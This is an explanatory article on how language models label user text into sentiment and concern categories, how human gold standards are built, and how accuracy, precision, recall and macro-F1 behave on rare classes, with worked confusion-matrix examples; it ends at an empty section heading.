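# Language models as labellers of user text: accuracy against human coders, sentiment and concern categories, and scoring on rare classes

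## What does a language model do when it labels user text?

Text labelling, also called annotation, coding or classification, means sorting pieces of writing into categories fixed in advance. Social scientists have long done it by hand to turn news reports or speeches into data they can count. Companies label reviews, support tickets and chat logs to learn, for example, what share of customers complain about the price or how opinion of a product changes after an update. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do much of this work because they can apply written instructions to raw text and cost very little per item. Readers usually see the results as percentages, such as the share of posts that are negative or about safety. How far to trust those percentages depends on how often the model's labels match those a careful person would give, and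 on which texts the two disagree about.

### From comment to category

An invented comment about a chatbot app reads, "Love the new voice mode, but it told my dad to double his blood pressure pills." A team that wants to know what its users worry about starts with a codebook, a written set of category definitions and rules for assigning texts to them. Almost all social scientists who code political texts use one, according to Halterman (2024) in *Codebook LLMs*. The codebook in this example has three labels: "cost" for complaints about prices and billing, "safety" for reports or fears of injury to someone, and "no concern" for everything else.

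A program pastes the codebook and the comment into a prompt, the text the model receives. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, used a short prompt that assigns the role of research assistant, defines five categories in a sentence each, gives the post and asks for only the label. The prompt was about 295 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text), and the answer was about five. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, used a longer template with a role, a definition of the topic, a description of the study and its data, category definitions, classification rules, the wording of the labels and an instruction to reason step by step.

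The model then generates its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software picks the most likely token, so the same comment should nearly always get the same label.

The model returns its answer as text, here presumably "safety", and another program has to convert it into a spreadsheet row. This step can fail because the model may instead return "Safety concern", "health", or a whole paragraph. Google Cloud's *Structured output* page describes a developer who expects "positive" or "negative" and gets a mixture that includes "good" and "bad". The remedy is a response schema, a template for the output that can include a closed list of permitted values. Even with a schema, the model can still choose the wrong label from the list.

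When nothing forces a model to choose from the list of categories, some of its answers fall outside it. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, counted such answers for Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), in a test that deliberately shuffled the definitions. About 1% of answers were invalid when the model had 8 or 12 categories, and 8.6% when it had 49. The score also depends on how researchers treat these answers. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, counted unreadable answers as errors on their main dataset of political events. On a second dataset, they assigned them all to the class "conflict", where some would be right by luck.

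For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, most of them at Google, used Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to search 5.7 million Reddit posts for accounts of harm from AI. They tried a filtering prompt on 124 posts they had labelled by hand, then on 310 more, and rewrote it when they saw a pattern in the mistakes. One revision told the model to leave out generic complaints about account access. They set the temperature to zero and supplied a schema, which for some tasks included a certainty score from 0 to 100 or a written justification. All stages took 10.7 million model calls and cost $3,515, or about 33 cents per thousand calls.

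### Which rule the model applies

A correct label doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The model might label a comment about pills "safety" because the comment fits the codebook's definition, or because medicines and the word "safety" often occur together in its training data. The reason matters only when the codebook departs from ordinary usage, for instance by putting leaked passwords under "privacy" and reserving "safety" for bodily harm.

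Mishra and colleagues tested whether models follow the definitions they are given by moving each definition to a different label name, so that the definition of a rally might appear under "march". A model that followed the definitions would change its answers to match, but Mistral-7B mostly didn't. On news reports of American protests, its answers matched the moved definition 10.8% of the time and the original label 55.8% of the time. On sentences from party manifestos, they matched 3.2% and 30.3% of the time, and most of the remaining answers matched neither. Fine-tuning, which is further training on texts that humans have already labelled, strengthened the original pairing in every case and seldom made the model more responsive to the definitions. A model can therefore score better against old human labels without applying the written rules more closely.

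Definitions still help. In a study by He and colleagues, four small open-weight models used a codebook for political events in which an announced hunger strike counts as a threat, one under way as a protest, and one called off as yielding. Their average macro-F1 (a score that gives every category equal weight) was 0.457 with label names alone and 0.633 with full definitions, worked examples and rules for borderline cases. But when the researchers reversed the order of the entries in the fuller codebook and changed nothing else, 21.2% of the answers on a set of 312 examples changed.

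The models in these tests were small, and the large commercial ones may well be more consistent, but that needs checking. An easy way to check is to rerun a sample with the categories in another order and count how many labels change. It also seems wise to choose label names whose everyday meaning is close to the definition.

### One label or several, tone or worry

Suppose the comment continued, "and I pay $20 a month for this." Now "cost" and "safety" both fit. If the scheme allows only one label per text, the codebook needs a rule for choosing between them. If it allows several, the labeller decides yes or no for each category, and the comment can count under both.

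Rowe and colleagues allowed several labels per post. Gemini could assign a post to any of 12 categories and 47 subcategories, provided its stated certainty was at least 70%. It labelled 45% of the posts "user frustration", 16% AI hallucinations and inaccuracies, and 14% psychological distress. The researchers attributed the high share for frustration partly to the scheme, since people who describe some other harm are often frustrated as well. A one-label rule would have put many of the same posts in other categories and lowered the 45%. Percentages from single-label and multi-label schemes are therefore not comparable, and those from a multi-label scheme need not add up to 100.

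A sentiment label records the overall tone of a text, usually as positive, neutral or negative, while a concern category records what the writer is worried or complaining about. The pills comment opens with "love" but reports something dangerous, and "Does this app store my location?" is neutral in tone but raises a privacy concern. Neither label can be worked out from the other, so a team that wants both has to ask the model for both. In *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026), for example, Google's Gemma 3 model labelled posts from X for both sentiment and topic.

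Even "sentiment" has more than one meaning. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about chatbots, defines it as the author's stance toward the AI system that the post mentions. Someone grieving over a discontinued AI companion writes in a negative tone but may feel warmly toward it. A labeller whose codebook defines sentiment as tone could label that post negative, while one using the study's definition could label it positive.

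### From word lists to prompts

The oldest automatic method is to count words from a list. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan asked two graduate students to list words that mark good and bad film reviews, such as "dazzling" and "awful", and had a program count them. On 700 positive and 700 negative reviews, the two students' lists reached accuracies (the share of texts labelled correctly) of 58% and 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Many reviews contained none of the listed words, and a sentence can be negative without containing a negative word, as in "How could anyone sit through this movie?"

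Pang and colleagues then trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled reviews which words go with which verdict. The classifiers labelled between about 73% and 83% of the reviews correctly. The researchers deliberately balanced the two classes and did not study uneven ones, though real user feedback is seldom balanced.

Trained classifiers need examples labelled by people. To get them, researchers either taught assistants to apply a codebook (trained coders) or paid strangers by the item on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk (crowd workers). Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, bought 21,690 crowd labels for $25.82. When they asked workers to rate the emotions in news headlines, the average of four workers' ratings agreed with the experts' ratings about as well as a single expert's did. Two workers were enough for anger or sadness,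 but ten were not enough for fear.

A prompted model needs neither a word list nor a training set of its own. *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (2022) tested one of OpenAI's models as a labeller, but the better-known result comes from *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023). They used 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about how social media platforms moderate content. The tasks included judging whether a text was relevant, what its topic was and which side it took. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and crowd workers the same instructions they had written for their trained coders, who were political science students. They chose crowd workers who were based in the United States and had high approval ratings. Measured against the trained coders' labels, the model was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than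 the crowd workers. Each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's.

The title is accurate, but people have often taken it to mean more than it does. Trained coders supplied the correct answers, so the accuracy comparison could not show the model beating them. Gilardi and colleagues also scored only the texts on which two trained coders agreed, which removed many of the hard cases. The model's accuracy was also middling in places, ranging from 59% to 83% across datasets on the yes-or-no question of relevance.

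The study's other headline result, that ChatGPT's "intercoder agreement" exceeded that of the trained coders, compares two different things. The coders' 79% is how often two people chose the same label. ChatGPT's 91% or 97%, depending on the temperature, is how often two runs of the same program did, and a program that answered "irrelevant" to everything would score 100% on this measure.

Models have improved since GPT-3.5 Turbo, which labelled 79.6% of a balanced set of 500 posts correctly on Haman's benchmark. The best cheap models of September 2025 reached 97 to 99% on a larger set with many more sarcastic posts. The benchmark consists of synthetic posts whose labels three stronger models had agreed on. Haman checked the labels afterwards, but the scores still measure how well models match other models on clear cases.

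### Counting hits and misses

Researchers test how well a model labels by comparing its labels with a gold standard, the human labels that count as correct for a sample of texts. In careful work, coders settle their disagreements before these labels become the standard. Researchers then cross-tabulate the human and model labels in a table called a confusion matrix. Here is one for 1,000 invented comments under the three-label codebook.

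| Human label | Model: no concern | Model: cost | Model: safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concern | 870 | 20 | 10 | 900 |
| Cost | 28 | 40 | 2 | 70 |
| Safety | 16 | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 914 | 62 | 24 | 1,000 |

Each row shows how the model labelled the comments that share one human label. The diagonal (870, 40 and 12) counts the comments where the model's label matches the human one. The prevalence of a class is the share of texts that truly belong to it. Here, the human totals give a prevalence of 90% for "no concern", 7% for "cost" and 3% for "safety".

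For "safety", the 1,000 comments fall into four groups. The model correctly labelled 12 comments "safety" (true positives) and wrongly gave that label to another 12 (false positives), of which 10 were really "no concern" and 2 were "cost". It missed 18 "safety" comments (false negatives) and correctly left the label off the remaining 958 (true negatives). The standard measures are ratios of these counts.

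- **Precision** is the share of the texts the model put in a class that belong there: 12 / (12 + 12) = 0.50.
- **Recall**, or sensitivity, is the share of the texts that belong in the class that the model found: 12 / (12 + 18) = 0.40.
- **Specificity** is the share of the texts outside the class that the model kept out: 958 / (958 + 12) = 0.988.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 / (0.50 + 0.40) = 0.44.

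Half of the comments the model labels "safety" are not safety concerns, and it misses more than half of the real ones. Someone who reads the 24 comments labelled "safety" will spot the false alarms. The 16 safety comments labelled "no concern" are much harder to notice because they are mixed in with 898 others. For "cost", precision is 40/62 (0.65) and recall is 40/70 (0.57). For "no concern", both are above 0.95.

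F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because it stays near the lower of the two. A model that labelled only one comment "safety", and did so correctly, would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/30. The ordinary average would be 0.52, but the F1 would be 0.06. If a model never uses a label, its precision for that label is zero divided by zero, so researchers need a convention. *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic posts about anxiety, sets the value to 0.

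Precision also depends on prevalence, so a specially built test set can give a very different score. If the same model, with a recall of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.988, were tested on 500 safety comments and 500 others, it would find 200 of the safety comments and wrongly add about 6 of the others. Its precision would be 0.97, compared with 0.5 in the example above.

The make-up of the sample can also distort recall. Rowe and colleagues checked their Reddit filter on 50 posts it had kept and 50 it had rejected, and reported a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97. Those figures correspond to 35 correct posts among the 50 kept and one missed post among the 50 rejected. But in the full collection, the filter rejected about nine posts for every one it kept. If one in 50 of the 5.2 million rejected posts was a miss, the filter missed about 100,000 posts about AI harms and found about 400,000,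 for a recall of about 0.80. This estimate rests on a single missed post, so the true recall could be well above or below it.

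## How is a human gold standard made, and how far can it be trusted?

Precision, recall and F1 are all calculated as if the human label were correct. But people misread texts and interpret labelling rules differently, so a gold standard contains errors. How researchers choose the texts and produce the labels can change a model's score a great deal.

### From draft codebook to frozen test set

Making a gold standard starts with a draft codebook. The leftover category needs particular care because authors tend to define it only by what it isn't. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, audited a codebook for political violence in Pakistan that reserved "other" for any event that "does not fit into the other categories". Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, assigned "other" to only 42% of the texts that human coders had put there. It labelled another 30% "assassination", because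 that entry covered any body found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li gave "other" its own conditions and limited "assassination" to reports indicating that someone had singled out the victim. In a scheme for user comments, "no concern" is the category most likely to need its own conditions.

Coders then practise on a pilot batch, compare their answers and clarify the rules. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026), three coders did three such rounds on 289 messages, then divided the other 2,271 among themselves. This let them label many more messages than triple coding would have, but only one person labelled each of the 2,271.

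For a gold standard, at least two people should label every text without seeing each other's answers or the model's. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a survey of software engineering research, two coders separately labelled the same 100 papers after the codebook was frozen. Of the 88 papers that could be compared, they agreed on the research problem (22 options) for 66% and on the research posture (three options) for 86%.

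In the next step, adjudication, the coders discuss their disagreements or another person decides. The researchers also set some texts aside as a test set, which they use only for scoring. They can consult the remaining development texts as often as they like while improving the prompt or codebook. Tai and Li's audit shows that gains on the development texts can shrink on the test set. Their revisions raised the F1 for "other" from 0.40 to 0.57 on the development texts and from 0.43 to 0.54 on the test set. Macro-F1 over all 12 classes rose by 0.032 on the development texts but only 0.003 on the test set.

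### Agreement before and after discussion

Agreement between coders is informative only if researchers calculate it from the labels the coders chose before discussing them. If two coders disagree on 30 of 100 comments and then discuss them until they settle every one, their agreement rises from 70% to 100%. Two coders who began with only five disagreements would also finish at 100%.

Training can raise agreement in a similar way before the coding starts. Tai and Li cite a codebook that sorts statements about European summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or merely describes. The original coders, after several rounds of training, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (1 would be perfect agreement). Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Much of the difference probably comes from conventions the original team worked out in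 conversation and never wrote down. The codebook also contradicts itself, since one passage treats statements about what Europe "must" do as descriptive, while another lets statements about the future count as claiming credit.

A model has only the written codebook, so scoring it against the trained team's labels partly tests whether it can infer the team's unwritten rules. Nakamura and colleagues did not let their three human coders discuss hard cases, because discussion could have given them information that the models lacked. This restriction makes sense for comparing people with models, but it is a poor way to produce the best possible labels.

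Adjudication could also just make coders conform to each other. Comparing the adjudicated labels with those of someone who took no part can test this. For *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to pushy users, the author revised their own labels before a second person coded independently. On the two codes that gained most from the revision, Cohen's kappa between the author and the second person rose from 0.33 to 0.83 and from 0.26 to 0.80. In this case, at least, the revised labels were closer to what a fresh reader would choose.

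Readers often can't tell which of these steps a study's researchers took. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that dataset creators often don't properly report who the annotators were, how they worked and how the results were checked.

### What to do with disputed texts

Some disagreements arise because annotators apply different standards, and discussion can't fix these as it can fix slips. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of its 15,383 training posts. On 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive", which suggests that they differed over how severe a post must be to count as hate speech. A majority vote gives each of these posts a label but doesn't give a model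 a rule to follow.

Researchers can also drop the disputed texts, but this makes the test easier. Suppose coders agree on 800 of 1,000 comments, and a model labels 95% of those correctly but only 60% of the other 200. Its accuracy on the full set is 88%, but the researchers will report 95% if they drop the disputed comments.

The gap in this example is invented, but studies have found the same pattern. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) scored a classifier of offensive language separately on texts with high, medium and low agreement among annotators. Performance fell sharply as agreement declined, and the best F1 on the most disputed texts was 0.574. Nakamura and colleagues also found that language models disagree with each other more on texts that people disagree about. Gilardi and colleagues left disputed texts out of their accuracy figures, so those figures are probably too high.

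Dropping disputed texts can still be reasonable if the researchers disclose it. *HateCheck* (2020) is a set of short test cases, each meant to check a particular skill in detecting hate speech, so the correct label for each should be clear. *HateCheck* removed 22 cases on which fewer than four of five annotators agreed with the intended label, along with others built from the same templates, 173 of 3,901 in total. For a sample of real user text, it is better to report the score both with and without the disputed items.

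### Finding enough rare cases

A random sample is the easiest to interpret because it has roughly the same mix of classes as the whole collection. But it contains few rare cases. If 3% of comments are about safety, 300 random comments will include about nine, and each one the model misses will lower its recall for safety comments by about 11 percentage points.

Tai and Li offer a rule of thumb for how many texts of a class a test needs to show whether a change to the codebook helped. Suppose the change corrects *d* of the class's *n* texts and spoils none. Recall rises by *d*/*n*, with a standard error of about √*d*/*n*, so the gain is about √*d* standard errors. An 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level requires about 2.8 standard errors, so the change must correct about 8 texts (2.8² ≈ 8). If the mistake it fixes affects 8% of the class, the test needs about 100 texts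 from that class. Finding 100 safety comments by random sampling would take more than 3,300 labels.

Tai and Li could draw equal numbers from most classes because their collections already had human labels. Researchers without such labels often use a model to find candidates, for example by drawing the same number of texts from each class it predicts. This can inflate recall, as in Rowe and colleagues' check of their Reddit filter.

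In a hypothetical collection of 100,000 comments with the same proportions as the earlier confusion matrix, the model labels 2,400 comments "safety", 6,200 "cost" and 91,400 "no concern". It correctly labels 1,200 of the 3,000 real safety comments, so its recall is 0.40. If researchers draw 200 comments from each predicted class, the "safety" batch will contain about 100 real safety comments, the "cost" batch six or seven, and the "no concern" batch three or four. The model's apparent recall in this sample is 0.91, or 100 of about 110 safety comments. This is too high because most of the safety comments it missed are among the 91,400 labelled "no concern", and a batch of 200 includes very few of them.

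Weighting each sampled comment by the number of comments it represents corrects this on average. That number is 12 in the "safety" batch, 31 in the "cost" batch and 457 in the "no concern" batch. But the estimate then depends heavily on a few comments. The estimated recall would be about 0.52 if the "no concern" batch happened to contain two safety comments, and about 0.37 if it contained four.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, the Reddit study of AI model releases, ran a first classifier with a simple prompt and sampled 50 posts from each of the three classes it predicted. Three annotators then labelled all 150 posts. By majority vote, 26 were positive, 82 neutral and 42 negative, so at most 26 of the 50 posts that the first classifier labelled positive were positive by that vote.

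The final classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.81 on these posts, with recall of 0.85 for positive posts and 0.95 for negative ones. The sampling may have raised those recall figures, since both classifiers used the same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the researchers didn't weight the results. Any distortion should be far smaller than in the safety example because none of the three classes is rare.

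Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, collected 65,173 Reddit comments about three misleading claims, one of them that a billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California. They used GPT-4o to suggest comments that expressed belief in a claim, corrected it or did neither, and a human annotator accepted or rejected each suggestion. The final set of 900 had exactly 100 comments of each kind for each claim. Two annotators agreed on 83.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.752. Nobody knows the natural shares of the three classes, so the results can't be reweighted to match them, and precision on this set is a poor guide to precision in the full collection.

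GPT-4o may also have favoured comments that are easy for language models to label. To check, Lee and colleagues ran BART-MNLI, an older and smaller model, on the 900 comments and on 900 random ones. Its average confidence was 0.62 on the first set and 0.60 on the random set, and they concluded that any bias was negligible. That conclusion seems too strong, because the random set probably includes many more comments that neither express belief in the claim nor correct it. The averages therefore can't show whether, among comments that express belief, the ones GPT-4o passed over were harder to label than the ones it suggested. Still, a bias toward language models would have worked against the study's main result, that RoBERTa, a small model fine-tuned on these comments, had a macro-F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.50 for the best prompted model.

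*Identifying Patient-Recognised Care Practices and Variation in Positive Feedback Content* (He, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied praise from hospital patients in China. Two coders first labelled 1,100 comments to refine the codebook. A program that combined keyword rules with judgements from the language model DeepSeek-R1 then sorted 115,466 comments into five classes. The researchers sampled 600 comments across those classes, overrepresenting the small ones. General praise made up 75% of the collection but only 25% of the sample (150 comments), while three small leftover classes made up 0.7% of the collection and a third of the sample (200 comments).

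The two coders labelled the 600 comments without seeing the program's output. Before discussion, they agreed on 91.33%, with a kappa of 0.880. After weighting, agreement was 97.21% and kappa was 0.927. The unweighted figures describe a sample full of odd cases, while the weighted ones estimate how often the coders would agree on a random sample of the 115,466 comments. In the weighted figures, each sampled comment of general praise counts for 580 comments, while each comment in the smallest class counts for one, because the sample included all 55 of them. The kappa of 0.927 is therefore almost no evidence of how well the coders agreed on the leftover classes. It also measures agreement between the two people, not the program's accuracy.

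Weighting can't account for texts that had no chance of entering the sample. Another model had already screened 215,690 comments for positive content and rejected 100,224 of them, and the researchers drew all 600 test comments from the rest. The test therefore can't show whether that model wrongly rejected any praise. He, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured the accuracy of the whole process. They would also need to label a sample of the rejected comments to do so.

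### Errors that stay in the gold standard

Mistakes in human labels distort scores most for rare classes. Suppose coders correctly label all 30 safety comments in a set of 1,000 but also label 9 of the 900 "no concern" comments as "safety", an error rate of 1%. A model that labelled every comment correctly would agree with the coders on 99.1% of comments, but its measured recall for "safety" would be only 30/39, or 0.77.

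*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that between 6% and 21% of the labels in several existing datasets were wrong, and that correcting them may raise language models' measured performance by up to 15%. The researchers looked for errors where models disagreed with the human label. When the models were more than 95% confident in these disagreements, the human label was wrong in over two-thirds of cases.

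Rechecking the texts on which a model and the gold standard disagree is a good way to find errors, but rechecking only those texts biases the test set in the model's favour. Each correction either raises the model's score or leaves it unchanged, and mistakes that the model and the coders share remain hidden. A fair recheck should also include a random sample of the texts on which they agree.

Even a blind adjudicator can't fully remove the model's influence. For *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), two annotators and a classifier labelled 98 items, and a third person, who saw none of those labels, settled the 15 on which the three disagreed. The researchers still declined to call the result independent of the classifier, because the classifier had influenced which items were sampled and which were adjudicated.

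Other errors can be found only by comparing similar texts. In the Pakistan data, Tai and Li found near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses, some of which human coders had labelled as attacks on civilians and others as attacks on combatants. A labeller that gave all these reports the same label would be marked wrong on some of them, whichever label it chose. Tai and Li did not change that part of the codebook because the problem was in the labels.

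### Estimating accuracy without a gold standard

Latent class analysis does not need a gold standard. It treats the true label as unknown and every labeller, human or machine, as an imperfect test, much as epidemiologists do with medical tests when none is fully reliable. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a classic version by Dawid and Skene. A program starts with a guess at each text's true label, such as the majority vote. It uses these guesses to estimate how often each labeller makes each kind of mistake, then uses those error rates to improve the guesses. It repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

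The data must contain enough information to estimate all the unknowns. When two labellers answer yes or no, there are four combinations of answers. Their shares add up to 100%, so the data supply three independent numbers. The five unknowns are the prevalence and each labeller's sensitivity and specificity. A second group of texts with a different prevalence supplies three more numbers but adds only one unknown, so there are now six of each. This works only if each labeller is equally accurate on both groups and the two make their mistakes independently.

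Denis-Robichaud, Carabin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach*, applied the idea to Canadian tweets about COVID-19. They used tweets from two periods, one before most adults could get a vaccine and one after. Five crowd workers and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labelled 443 tweets by topic and 801 by whether they supported public health measures. The seventh labeller was a keyword filter for topics and an older neural network for sentiment. The researchers allowed for labellers making the same mistakes. They estimated these sensitivities and specificities:

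| Class | Older tool: sensitivity | Older tool: specificity | GPT-4o-mini: sensitivity | GPT-4o-mini: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Mask-wearing | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Social distancing | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| In support | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Neutral | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Against | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

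The crowd workers also made errors, with an estimated sensitivity between 0.84 and 0.88 for vaccination and between 0.66 and 0.82 for social distancing. GPT-4o-mini found an estimated 63% of the tweets against the measures, while most workers found 54% to 61%. But the workers raised fewer false alarms, with specificities of 0.94 to 1.00. If the researchers had used the workers' labels as a gold standard, they would have counted some of the model's correct labels as errors.

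The estimates for mask-wearing look doubtful. The workers agreed almost perfectly on this topic, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two labellers) of 0.89, compared with 0.44 for sentiment. But the analysis put their sensitivity at 0.67 to 0.73, which is possible only if they mostly missed the same tweets. The estimates also imply that half or more of the 443 tweets were about masks, although the keyword filter flagged only 156 and GPT-4o-mini 175. These extra mask tweets come largely from the statistical model's assumptions about shared mistakes. When Denis-Robichaud and colleagues merged the two periods, the estimated sensitivity for masks rose. When they changed the starting assumptions, the calculation for masks did not converge.

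Shared mistakes are a problem for latent class methods in general. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that if labellers' errors are not independent, the Dawid and Skene approach can only narrow the error rates to a range. Language models' errors are probably often not independent, because the models learn from much the same text. Repeated runs of one model are even more alike. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) presents a method for such runs that can work without gold labels under certain conditions, but it is more vulnerable to a wrong statistical model than methods that use gold labels.

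Labellers can also agree with each other without measuring what the codebook describes. If a codebook limits "safety" to bodily harm but every labeller also applies it to stolen passwords, latent class analysis will treat the broader meaning as correct and overestimate their accuracy.

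## Why does accuracy mislead when one class dominates, and what does macro-averaged F1 show instead?

The model labelled 922 of the 1,000 invented comments in the confusion matrix correctly (870 "no concern", 40 "cost" and 12 "safety"), for an accuracy of 0.922. A program that labelled every comment "no concern" would get 900 right, and its accuracy of 0.900 is the majority-class baseline. The model beats this baseline by only 22 comments, but it is much more useful than the program because it correctly labels 52 of the 100 comments about cost or safety, while the program gets all 100 wrong.

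Accuracy can also fall when a model gets better at finding the rare class. Suppose the team rewrites the prompt, and the model now finds 24 of the 30 safety comments, up from 12, but wrongly labels 30 "no concern" comments "safety", up from 10. Accuracy drops from 0.922 to 0.914, because the model raises 20 more false alarms but finds only 12 more safety comments. A team that chose prompts by accuracy would go back to the old one, which misses 18 safety comments rather than 6.

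### Three ways to average F1

Researchers can also calculate a class's F1 straight from the counts, as twice the number of correct labels divided by the number of texts people put in the class plus the number the model put there:

- no concern: 2 × 870 / (900 + 914) = 0.96
- cost: 2 × 40 / (70 + 62) = 0.61
- safety: 2 × 12 / (30 + 24) = 0.44

Macro-averaged F1, or macro-F1, is the plain average of these per-class scores, which here is (0.96 + 0.61 + 0.44) / 3 = 0.67. The 30 safety comments therefore count as much as the 900 that raise no concern. The program that labels everything "no concern" has an F1 of 0.95 for that class and 0 for the other two, so its macro-F1 is 0.32. The rewritten prompt, which lowered accuracy, raises macro-F1 to 0.71.

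Weighted F1 multiplies each class's F1 by the class's share of the texts and adds the results: 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.07 × 0.61 + 0.03 × 0.44 = 0.92. Larger classes get more weight, so the score doesn't correct for uneven classes, although its name suggests that it does. "Safety" contributes only 0.013 to the total, so a model that missed every safety comment would score almost the same. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy.

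Micro-F1 pools the counts from all classes. It is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the total true positives, false positives and false negatives. When every text has exactly one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy, so reporting both adds no information. They are equal because each mistake creates one false positive, for the class the model assigned, and one false negative, for the correct class. The model made 78 mistakes, so the pooled counts are 922 true positives, 78 false positives and 78 false negatives. Pooled precision and recall are both 922 / (922 + 78) = 0.922, so their harmonic mean, micro-F1, is also 0.922.

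The choice of average can change which labeller scores higher. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, rescored four programs that sort 30-second stretches of brain recordings into five stages of sleep. A random forest had the second-highest micro-F1 (0.817) but the lowest macro-F1 (0.724). A support vector machine had the lowest micro-F1 (0.797), but its macro-F1 of 0.750 was higher than the random forest's.

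### Two formulas with one name

Some papers use the name macro-F1 for a different score. They average precision and recall separately over the classes, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the 1,000 comments, average precision is 0.699 and average recall is 0.646, which gives 0.671. The average of the three F1 scores is 0.670, so the two methods give nearly the same result here.

The two ways of computing macro F1 can give very different scores when some classes have high precision and low recall and others have the reverse. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) gives an example with 10,200 cases. A labeller puts 10,100 of them in class A, where only 100 belong, and correctly puts the other 100 in class B. It is right about 2% of the time. Class A has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01, and class B has the reverse. Each class has an F1 of 0.02, so the average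 F1 is also 0.02. But average precision and average recall are both about 0.5, so computing F1 from those averages gives 0.50.

Macro-F1 here means the average of the per-class F1 scores, which Opitz and Burst recommend over the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. They proved that the harmonic mean is never lower than macro-F1 and can exceed it by any amount less than 0.5. When they simulated random guessing on two classes split 95 to 5, the luckiest guesser scored about 0.41 on macro-F1 and about 0.56 on the harmonic mean.

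Readers often can't tell which formula a paper used. Opitz checked 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, and only 10 gave a formula for their score. One team in the 2023 competition tuned its system on one version of macro-F1 without realising the organisers used the other.

### How far a few rare texts can move the score

Macro-F1 is also noisy because it gives rare classes equal weight. The recall of 0.40 for "safety" is based on only 30 comments, and another random sample of 1,000 comments would give a somewhat different figure by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.58, so the model may find a quarter of safety comments or more than half. For "no concern", with 900 comments, the interval is only 0.95 to 0.98.

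Takahashi and colleagues derived a confidence interval for macro-F1. For the 1,000 comments, their method gives an interval of 0.60 to 0.74, while the interval for accuracy is 0.91 to 0.94. About three-quarters of the variance in macro-F1 comes from the 42 comments that people, the model or both labelled "safety".

These intervals are too narrow when the sample is small. Takahashi and colleagues simulated a case with one class at 80% and two at 10% each. Intervals that should have contained the true macro-F1 95% of the time did so 79% of the time with 25 texts, 91% with 100 and 94% with 500.

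Published comparisons sometimes rest on very few texts. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (Binkhonain and Alfayaz, 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and four other models on sorting software requirements into ten classes. It used macro-F1 because the classes were uneven in size, but the test set was only a tenth of about 370 texts. The smallest classes had 10 to 21 texts in the whole collection, which leaves one or two each for the test. Gemini's macro-F1 was 0.83 with no examples in the prompt, 0.89 with one, 0.83 with three and 0.90 with five. If a class has a single test text, getting it wrong reduces that class's F1 to zero, which lowers macro-F1 across ten classes by up to 0.1. One text could therefore account for any of these changes, so they are weak evidence about how many examples to use.

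*Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026) reports micro, macro and weighted scores but treats micro-F1 as the main one, because several categories were so small that macro-F1 was unstable. Micro-F1 is steadier only because it mostly measures performance on the common categories. If the rare categories matter, merging the smallest ones or labelling more texts makes more sense than relying on micro-F1.

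### Missing classes and texts with several labels

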